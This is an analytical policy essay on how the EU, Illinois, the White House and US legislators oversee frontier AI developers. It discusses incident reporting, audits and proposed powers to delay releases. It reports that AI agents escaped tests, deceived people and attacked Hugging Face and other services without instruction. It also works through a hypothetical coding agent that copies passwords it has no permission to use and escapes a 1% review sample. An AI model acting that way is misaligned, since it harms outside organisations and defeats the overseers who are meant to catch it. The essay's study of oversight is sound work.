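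Euronews reported in October that the Commission is separately investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions include whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

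On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Public reports so far describe questions to companies, not fines or recalls. Soares reports that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said requests alone are not enough to enforce the Act. That is true, but four months is a short time to build a case that would survive in court.

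Staffing is a more serious concern. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, about one for each provider that received a request. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. He also complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post.

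### Companies still propose their own limits

The code requires companies to define and justify measurable risk levels, normally based on what a model can do, but it sets no maximum risk that applies to every company. Suppose one company will not release a model that could shut down a hospital's network without help, while another draws the line at a national power grid. Both limits are measurable, yet a model that can shut down hospital networks but not power grids would be unacceptable at the first company and could be acceptable at the second.

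The code requires a company's levels for each risk to include at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI has already rated its Astra models Critical for cyber risk, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, so the framework it gives the AI Office needs a level above Critical. This makes OpenAI consider the next level of danger before a model reaches it, but does not prevent the release of a model that has reached Critical.

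Critics can therefore fairly complain that companies still judge themselves. The code subjects the company's judgement to checks by outside testers, an internal monitor and auditor, and an AI Office that sees unredacted reports. These checks make it much harder to misrepresent test results, but they help less when everybody agrees on the results and disagrees about whether the danger is worth accepting.

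The AI Office could challenge a limit that it considers too lax. Unlike in California, a company that follows its own lax framework may still break the law, because Article 55 requires it to reduce the risk adequately. This is the strongest part of the European system. To use it, the Commission would have to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable, because the code sets no number. If a company had carefully documented its reasoning, the Commission would struggle to win in court unless the company's limit was plainly unreasonable.

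Letting companies propose their own risk limits first was probably right in 2025, because nobody could have defended a single numerical limit for something like loss of control, but it would be a poor permanent arrangement. The AI Office now receives frameworks from many competitors, so it can compare them and ask the company with the weakest limit to justify it. If the office published the comparison, even without naming companies, outsiders could see how much the limits differ.

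For now, the company sets the limit, measures the risk with outside help, and decides whether to go ahead. The AI Office checks the company's reports and can test the model itself. The Commission can restrict a model or take it off the EU market, but a company does not need its approval before each release.

### Whether documentation slows releases

A company that releases a new model every few months may complain that this documentation slows it down. In the worst case, it would finish a model, spend 20 business days looking for outside testers and then give them another 20 to work. That adds eight weeks, about half of the 110 days between major releases that Gomez and colleagues cite. The company can avoid much of this delay by finding testers during training.

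The code reduces the burden in several ways:

- The full report can arrive up to 15 business days after release if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must immediately provide an interim report with its reasons for proceeding.
- A company can reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still valid, and sometimes cover several models in one report.
- Smaller companies can provide less detail.
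- A model that is similarly safe to one already assessed, or safer, does not need outside evaluation, regular six-monthly updates or a published summary of its report.

A model qualifies as similar only if it introduces no materially different ways of causing harm and scores no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. A cheaper version of an existing model might qualify, but a model that sets new records in hacking would not. The lighter treatment therefore does not speed up the releases that companies care about most, which is appropriate because those releases are also the most dangerous.

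As with marginal risk, small increases can add up if a company compares each model with the one before. The company must allow a wide margin for uncertainty, but the code does not clearly prevent this buildup. The AI Office could prevent it by insisting that companies compare each model with the last one that outsiders tested.

The 15-day delay is harder to defend. The interim report contains the company's reasons but does not have to include its full test results, and a dangerous model could do a lot of harm in three weeks. A company that has finished its assessment should already have most of the results written down. Much of the documentation records work that a careful company would do anyway, so companies have less reason to complain about writing it up than about the tests themselves.

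### The Hugging Face incident under the European rules

The code's deadlines start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI had linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion by 20 July 2026, and counting from that date gives the following deadlines.

| Type of incident | First report due | Does the incident fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days (22 July) | Probably not, since Hugging Face kept or regained control of its service |
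| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days (25 July) | Yes |
| Death of a person | 10 days (30 July) | No |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days (4 August) | Possibly, depending on how serious the harm to property was |

This is an easy case under the code's list because the code requires only that a model's involvement led to a serious breach. California's reporting test depended instead on whether the agents' deception demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

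The Act's own definition of a serious incident makes the answer less certain. The definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights duties, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and the code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own wording. OpenAI could therefore argue that a cybersecurity breach counts only if it also causes one of the listed harms. The code's drafters clearly meant to include such breaches, since they gave them a separate deadline, but a court might still side with OpenAI.

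Commentators disagree on whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that it did, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it did. Herbosch's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, though OpenAI avoided the question by reporting the incident.

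OpenAI did not always report incidents. In May, its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Commission confirmed that it had received no formal report, though the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the code also sets no deadline for reporting an event like the agents' posts on a German wiki. The EU's rules therefore have the same gap as California's for escapes that do little damage, although the EU's threshold for harm is much lower.

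Whether the rules cover a model used only internally depends on what the company uses it for. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But the Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. A company that eventually releases a model can satisfy both rules by assessing it throughout development. It is less clear whether the duties cover a prototype that the company never releases.

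The Commission has a stronger case when a model is in everyday internal use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) makes an exception for models that serve purely internal processes, but not for models with systemic risk. A company whose staff rely on such a model to write its products' code would struggle to call this research. The prototype in the Hugging Face incident was taking a hacking test, which looks much more like research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted by Soares, sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

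The other model in the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not confined to internal use, so the AI Office has a firmer basis for asking about it. But most of the agents ran on the prototype, and a company should not escape scrutiny because it never sold its most dangerous model. The sensible reading is that the exclusion protects research until the research affects people outside the company. The Act does not make this limit clear, and the EU should amend it to do so.

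Even with that change, withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop a test inside a company's data centre in the United States. Supervising such a test requires access to the company's internal work, which is one argument for mandatory outside audits like those in Illinois.

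## Illinois's audit law and the White House Accord: who checks the companies

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The requirement does not take effect until 2028. On 29 September, six companies promised President Donald Trump that they would hire outside auditors. That promise takes effect almost at once, but no law enforces it.

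### Compliance, adequacy and safety

An auditor can ask whether a company followed its safety framework, whether the framework is adequate, and whether the model is safe. A company can do well on one of these questions and badly on the others.

In a hypothetical example, a company's staff use a new model as a coding agent. The company promises in its framework that reviewers will read a random 1% of the agent's sessions each month. One month the agent runs 50,000 sessions, and in 20 of them it copies passwords that it has no permission to use. The reviewers read 500 sessions, as promised, and find nothing wrong. A 1% sample has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of missing all 20.

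| Question | How an auditor would answer it | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance: did the company follow its framework? | Read the review records and talk to the reviewers | Yes |
| Adequacy: is the framework good enough? | Work out what a 1% sample can catch | No. For a 95% chance of catching at least one bad session, reviewers would have to read about 7,000 |
| Safety: is the model safe to use with these safeguards? | Put the agent in a test environment with passwords lying around | No |

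The company passes its compliance audit while its agent is stealing passwords. A good auditor might notice that the sample is too small but could not fail the company for that, because the company did what it had promised.

Compliance is the easiest of the three to audit, since most of the evidence is in records the company already keeps. Judging adequacy requires a view on how much risk is tolerable, and nobody has given auditors the authority to settle that. Judging safety requires testing the model. Compliance audits are still worth having. A California legislator complained in August that it was unclear whether anyone was obeying the state's frontier AI law, and an audit would at least show whether companies were.

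### What the Illinois statute requires

Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains both the audit duty and the duty to write and follow a framework.

| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Large frontier developers, with the same computing and revenue thresholds as in California |
| When | Every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies, if that is later |
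| Against what | The company's framework, its transparency reports, its summaries of risk from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents |
| Independence | Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result |
| Contents of the report | Whether the company substantially complied, any material deviations, an assessment of its internal controls, the audit's methods, and any conflicts of interest |
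| Publication | A summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of the company receiving the report |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

The Illinois Act requires an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", and the duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), describes the audit more broadly, as covering "the Act's obligations". An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedure for handling incidents, because the framework must describe one, but does not have to check whether the company sent the state every required report. This looks like an oversight, because elsewhere the Act lets companies comply with equivalent federal rules instead only if those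 rules require audits of incident reporting.

The assessment of internal controls is the most promising part of the audit. It must cover whether the company has designated and empowered senior people to carry out its obligations. If an auditor had asked OpenAI staff in May 2026 who could stop a hacking test in the middle of the night, they might well have been unsure.

The statute only guarantees access to "materials". It does not mention interviews with staff or access to the model, so an uncooperative company could hand over documents and argue that it had done enough. The company may also forbid auditors to copy materials, restrict their note-taking, and make them read everything on its premises. These restrictions are reasonable for details of how the company protects its model weights, but much less so for the minutes of a risk committee.

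The word "substantially" leaves the auditor a lot of discretion. If a company followed 97 of the 100 procedures in its framework but skipped the three that matter most, the auditor's overall finding could still be favourable. Readers should still learn about the three, because the auditor must describe material deviations.

Readers may also see a heavily redacted report. Companies can remove whatever they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why. The state also receives the redacted copy, and officials who request access to the report get it with redactions. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, is entitled to unredacted frameworks.

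### How much pressure the law puts on companies

The Act requires a company to retain an auditor every year but sets no date by which the auditor must finish. A company could hire one in December 2028 and publish the first report in spring 2029. If the company put out a major release every 110 days, the rate Gomez and colleagues cite, it would by then have released about nine models since Pritzker signed the law.

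The fines are small for companies of this size. If each missed year counted as one violation, a company that skipped three audits would owe at most $7 million. Still, few companies would openly ignore the law to save the cost of an audit. The penalties matter more when combined with the audit's findings, because a company can also be fined for breaking its own framework, and the attorney general can use the auditor's list of deviations to find violations. Unfortunately, this strengthens the incentive that California's law already gives companies to keep their promises vague.

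Illinois also requires large developers to register. From 1 January 2027, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies the company and its contacts. The statement contains nothing about safety, so the requirement does not give the state a power to stop a dangerous model. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Apart from the audit, the law adds little to its predecessors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that it closely follows the definitions and structure of the laws in California and New York. Advocates had pushed for audits in those states too, but neither final law included them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026)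 describes the Illinois law as a move from companies' own documents to independent verification. That description is accurate but incomplete, because the auditor mostly checks whether a company kept promises it wrote itself.

### The four layers of the White House Accord

Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers. The administration prefers voluntary commitments, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is its main example. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

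The accord is two pages long, including the signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Meta's signature is the most notable because the company had refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU code but not the accord.

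The accord calls for four layers of control, which correspond roughly to the three lines model of doing, challenging and independently auditing the work.

| Layer | Its task under the accord | Place in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking systems in unintended ways | First line |
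| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | Second or third line, depending on whom the team reports to |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Outside the company's three lines |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other layers and ensure that the company fixes any faults | The board, to which internal audit answers |

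The accord has the board committee hear from "internal and external auditors", which suggests that the internal team is an audit function, independent of management. However, the White House's later list of deadlines describes a team that will monitor model safety, which is normally second-line work. A company could probably satisfy that description by renaming its existing safety team.

The accord asks for more than Illinois does in one respect, because its outside auditor must assess whether the controls work, while the Illinois auditor mainly assesses whether the company complied with its framework. In the password example, the review of 1% of sessions could pass in Illinois, but an auditor under the accord would have to report that it does not work. The accord weakens this advantage by requiring an "auditor or evaluator", which lets each company choose between the two. A company needs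 both, because an accounting firm would probably examine records and reporting lines, while a technical evaluator would try to get past the filters.

The board committee is supposed to hear about problems that executives would rather not deal with, and OpenAI's recent history shows why this might help. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. The newspaper had seen emails in which executives called for faster testing. But OpenAI's board already had a Safety and Security Committee. A committee can only act on problems it hears about, so the accord's requirement that auditors report directly to the committee matters more than the requirement to have one.

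### Deadlines for hiring, but not for finishing

The accord itself set no dates. A government task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force and chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took up the work. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported in October that it had adopted its charter. The task force met the six companies, and on 3 December the White House published the dates they had agreed to, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

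- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim to hold" a meeting of its board committee to review compliance.

A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. This could work well if the auditor points out standards that are too vague to test. But the auditor could also advise on the standards in January and then judge the company against them, which would compromise the auditor's independence.

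The first deadline also left only 19 business days after the announcement, one fewer than the EU code suggests for a public call for testers. The six companies had known since September that they would need an auditor, but a company that had not started looking would be tempted to add the audit to an existing contract.

Stan points out that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Several other matters are also unspecified:

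- whether the standards must be the same at all six companies
- whether anyone outside the company will see the auditor's findings
- whether a company can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes
- what happens to a company that breaks its commitments.

On breaches, Trump's answer was that the accord is "morally binding". Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism.

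State law partly fills this gap. From January 2027, Illinois will prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A company could therefore be fined for announcing a clean audit when its auditor had found serious faults, but probably not for saying nothing about the audit.

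The accord also does not excuse companies from the Illinois audit. The Act accepts a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute only if it contains equivalent rules on incident reporting and outside audits. The accord has no equivalent rules on incident reporting, and it leaves the auditing arrangements almost entirely unspecified.

### The administration's case for self-policing

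According to Duball, Trump told reporters that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" so far and expected the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misuse the technology. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

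The accord depends on outsiders being able to learn enough to judge the controls, even though companies know far more about their models than any official does. If the models are too complex for a government inspector, they are presumably too complex for the external auditor and most members of the board committee. That complexity is a good reason to give outsiders more time and better access. Law enforcement is also a poor answer to one of the accord's concerns. The FBI can arrest a criminal who uses a model to break into a company, but in the Hugging Face incident nobody had told the agents to attack.

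Speed is a much better argument for the accord. The six companies are due to have external auditors 93 days after signing it, while the Illinois duty begins almost 18 months after the governor signed the law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier congressional report on AI. Any detailed statute also risks becoming obsolete, and voluntary commitments are easier to revise. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start", and its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

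Londono (2026) takes a similar position in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute. He sees the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The speed argument justifies starting with a voluntary accord but not leaving out publication and completion dates. The companies could have promised to publish a summary of each audit by the following summer without waiting for Congress. If speed is the accord's main advantage over legislation, a deadline for results should matter more to the administration than a deadline for hiring.

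### Companies that choose and pay their auditors

Some critics think no such arrangement can work without legal force. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks requires "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race between developers. Liability is attractive partly because it does not depend on a company's choice of auditor. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action under California's computer fraud law over the Hugging Face incident. But a lawsuit normally comes after the harm, and the largest harms could exceed what any company can pay.

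A narrower criticism is that the companies select and pay the people who check them. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune commentary whose headline refers to a "giant loophole" in the White House deal, Avani Desai (2026) asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells the accredited AI assurance services she writes about. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), another auditor calls for rules for the profession, arguing that a credible audit market protects both the public and careful auditors, who would otherwise face cheaper, careless competitors.

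Both writers have a commercial interest in the rules they want. Strict accreditation would bring business to firms that already have it, and might shut out small nonprofits that understand the models better. Their argument is still sound, even if every auditor is honest. As an invented example, suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a client and expects to keep the contract for five years. A damning report in the first year puts $8 million of future income at risk. Both sides know the company can hire a different firm next year, so it doesn't have to threaten anyone.

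Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the result, which addresses the crudest conflict of interest. The law does not limit how many years a company can keep the same auditor or stop the company from dismissing an auditor after a bad report, and it does not clearly prevent auditors from also selling the company consulting services. The audit report must disclose conflicts of interest, which helps, though readers would have to know what to look for.

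Public companies in the United States also choose and pay their financial auditors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms and discipline those that do poor work. Neither Illinois nor the accord sets up anything comparable, so an audit firm that approves unsafe controls risks little except its reputation, and even that risk is small if companies keep its reports secret.

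Illinois will split the cost of administering the Act among large developers through fees. Legislators could improve the system by extending these fees to pay for the audits and letting a state agency assign the auditors. The companies would still pay, but auditors would not have to please them to keep getting work. The state would need staff who can tell a good auditor from a bad one, and a badly run agency might choose worse auditors than a careful company would.

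### The supply of auditors and standards

Two groups could do this work, but each lacks part of what it needs. Accounting and cybersecurity firms know how to sample records, trace decisions and document conflicts of interest. They are clearly interested. The accounting firm EY, which sells assurance services, has published advice on the accord for company directors, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). But accounting training does not cover how to find a jailbreak or tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming.

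Technical evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular can do those things, but there are few of them, and the same ones are used repeatedly. METR, for example, reviewed parts of two of Anthropic's risk reports and also helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Its small team needed an OpenAI model to read all the evidence in that investigation. More capable models could let a small team audit a large company, but the auditors would then rely on a product made by the company they were auditing or one of its rivals.

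The Illinois statute allows joint teams of accountants and technical evaluators, which is a sensible way to stretch a small supply of experts. An auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm can qualify by hiring evaluators for the technical work. This requirement is easy to meet, because the statute does not say how many experts a firm needs or how much of the audit they must do. MultiState notes that the 2028 start gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the expertise the law will require.

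Auditing standards are less developed than staffing. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial auditing. Such standards cover how to plan an audit, gather evidence and report the findings, which is enough for a compliance audit because the company's framework sets the criteria. They do not specify whether reading 1% of an agent's sessions is adequate, or how many bypass attempts a filter should withstand. The EU's unfinished harmonised standards might eventually cover some of these points.

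Under the accord, the six companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They have most of the relevant knowledge, so they should be involved, but they also have a reason to prefer standards they already meet. In the meantime, each company will write its own minimum standards by the end of January, so clean audits at two companies could reflect very different standards. Publishing the standards would at least let outsiders compare them.

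There are probably enough qualified firms to carry out the compliance audits that Illinois will require in 2028, but probably not enough to judge by early 2027 whether the safeguards work at all six companies, which the accord calls for. The companies would do better to admit this shortage and commission narrow audits, for example of who can stop a test and whether staff act on alerts, than to buy general assurances that nobody can yet give.

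Under both arrangements, the company sets the limits, measures the risk and decides whether to go ahead. An auditor who finds that a model is dangerous can tell the board but cannot delay its release. In Illinois, the auditor can also describe the problem in a report, part of which is made public.

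## Proposals to give outsiders the power to delay or stop a model

No US federal agency has a general power to delay a frontier model either. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for dangerous abilities, but only under voluntary agreements with developers. A company can refuse a test or release its model before the testers finish. According to an unsigned web commentary, *What's Happening Now*, an executive order also asks developers to voluntarily submit capable models for government cybersecurity tests.

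The Commerce Department can act much more forcefully when it treats access to a model as a matter of national security. In mid-2026, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models without defining its concerns. The government can therefore restrict a model overnight, but without published criteria a company cannot tell what it would have to change. The order restricted who could use the models, so a similar order to OpenAI would not have stopped the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

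Proposals to require permission go back at least to 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to take those licences away. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body that September. Critics objected that licences would protect the companies that already had them, and Congress never created the agency. President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

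### Who would decide, and on what evidence

The current proposals come from senators of both parties, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI, and nonprofits that have gone to court.

| Proposal | Who examines the model or decides | Evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Mark Warner's July bill | The National Security Agency (NSA) examines it | The model's weights and details of how it runs | At least 21 days before release |
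| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | The government examines it | Access to the model | 45 days before release |
| Hawley's bill | The Energy Department | Its own tests for dangerous behaviour | Before deployment |
| Amodei's plan | The government | Risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside the company | Training, use in building the next model, and release |
| OpenAI's proposal | The developers, by agreement | How well the model predicts text, among other measurements | When development reaches an agreed limit |
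| The nonprofits' lawsuit | A judge | Whatever the two sides present | At any time |

A company can normally challenge a federal agency's final order in court, where judges review whether the agency had adequate reasons. That could easily take a year, in which time a developer could release several more models, so the decision on whether the order stays in force during the appeal would largely settle the case. A law could require a panel with technical advisers to rule within weeks. OpenAI's proposal has no outside body to appeal to, which is worse for the public than for the companies, because nobody outside the companies could challenge a limit that was too lax.

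### Bills that require access before release

A July 2026 bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, would require testing before deployment but leave incident reporting voluntary, as Curi reported in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan* (2026). A developer that failed to register its model and give the NSA access would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, the minimum fine would be about 7% of revenue. It would be a much smaller share for the largest developers.

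The bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that can perform tasks that pose a serious risk, or that someone could modify to do so. This definition covers efficient models that fall below a computing threshold. But under the bill, as under California's reporting duty, a developer might have to test a model for dangerous abilities before knowing whether the law applied.

The NSA is also an awkward choice of examiner, because an agency that wants to use a model may be slow to call it too dangerous. The NSA has the skills to judge a model that can hack, but it hacks foreign targets itself, and CFR cites a report that Anthropic engineers were helping it do so.

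Warner's later bill, which would create an AI Safety Board, would give the government access to a model 45 days before release. It would also require incident reports within 30 days or, in some cases, 72 hours. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that outsiders would test it. If access had begun on the day of the announcement, a 21-day rule would not have delayed the release, but a 45-day rule would have moved it to 21 September. The UK's AI Security Institute published its contrary findings a week after that date, though testers usually know their results some time before they publish them. Early access would not have been enough without somebody who had the authority to extend the wait if testers found a serious problem near the end of it.

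Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, blocked the bill by objecting to it. A bill that skips the usual Senate debate needs every senator's consent, so one objection shows little about how a vote would go. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, generally favours lighter rules and in 2025 proposed letting AI companies apply for exemptions from federal regulations. Warner intends to keep pushing the bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

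Opponents of such bills often argue that delays would help China. Warner responds in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the country can strengthen safety without losing the race. He has a good case for a fixed delay before release, because a company could train its next model while it waits. Every model would reach customers 45 days later, but the delays would not add up from one model to the next.

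Hawley, also a Republican, introduced a tougher bill in 2025. It would fine companies at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), and has been with Cruz's committee since that September. Senate negotiators have also worked on a broader draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Whether this would be an improvement depends on how much state law it overrides. The country would be worse off if it lost Illinois's audits and no federal agency had the staff to use the power to block models.

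In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan have proposed independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Their bill is closer to Illinois's law than to a licensing system. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the earlier draft of the bill, tries to define an acceptable level of catastrophic risk mitigation in terms of a model's anticipated benefits, while few other proposals attempt a definition. An official would still have to decide how to weigh the benefits to a developer's customers against the risk of other people being killed.

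Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be more willing to legislate, though the White House may be unreceptive. Trump could veto a bill, so its supporters would probably need Republican votes.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's plan of November 2026 would apply earlier in development than an access period before release. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists its five principles: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Amodei also suggests that the government should be able to block training or releases.

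The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. This access is the most useful part of the plan for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which mainly involved an unreleased prototype. An evaluator inside the company might have heard in May that agents were reaching the internet. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators, but it can end the arrangement unless a law requires it to continue.

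For the speed limit, Amodei suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The effect depends on how much stronger the new model is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the next model requires 220 days of unaided work, and that the old model makes researchers 1.5 times as productive and keeps helping them during the wait.

| Wait before using the new model | Days to build the next model if the new one doubles productivity | Days if it quadruples productivity |
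|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 55 |
| 14 days | 114 | 64 |
| 60 days | 125 | 93 |
| 90 days | 133 | 111 |

Even a 90-day wait adds about 20% to the schedule if the new model is only modestly better, but it doubles the schedule if the model is far better. So the rule slows development most when AI is speeding it up most, which is when people have the least time to understand each new model. The rule would not have prevented the July attack, because a company should use the wait to test a model's hacking ability.

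Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, shorter than the recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) takes the gap as a sign of the pressure on AI companies. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. In the invented example, a 14-day wait would add between 3% and 16%.

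Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. During the delay it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The total suggests that the company had plenty of useful work to do while training was delayed, though it does not show how many of the issues were serious.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

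David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He means that large companies want rules they can afford but smaller rivals cannot. He argues that big developers can spread fixed costs over a single family of models, while businesses are building many small custom ones (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

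Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh most on small companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it, one with $500 million would spend 4%, and a start-up with $20 million would spend everything it had. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and customise. But that is a reason to apply rules more widely, which would make the cost problem worse. A better reply is that a law can exempt small developers, as California and Illinois do from their heaviest duties, although some dangerous models will then not be covered.

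Some of Amodei's positions also fit the charge poorly. He opposes a federal law that would block most stricter state laws, and he writes that following AI regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would ask for the opposite. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic's strategy, strongly agrees with Amodei on both points. Anthropic could still gain if its smaller rivals had to wait and pay, so legislators should judge each rule by its effects and ignore motive.

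*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks also argued in September that AI companies need no permission from Washington to slow down. That is true, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since paused some work. But a company can only slow itself, and competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, which is a good reason for them to want the government involved.

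### OpenAI's limit based on perplexity

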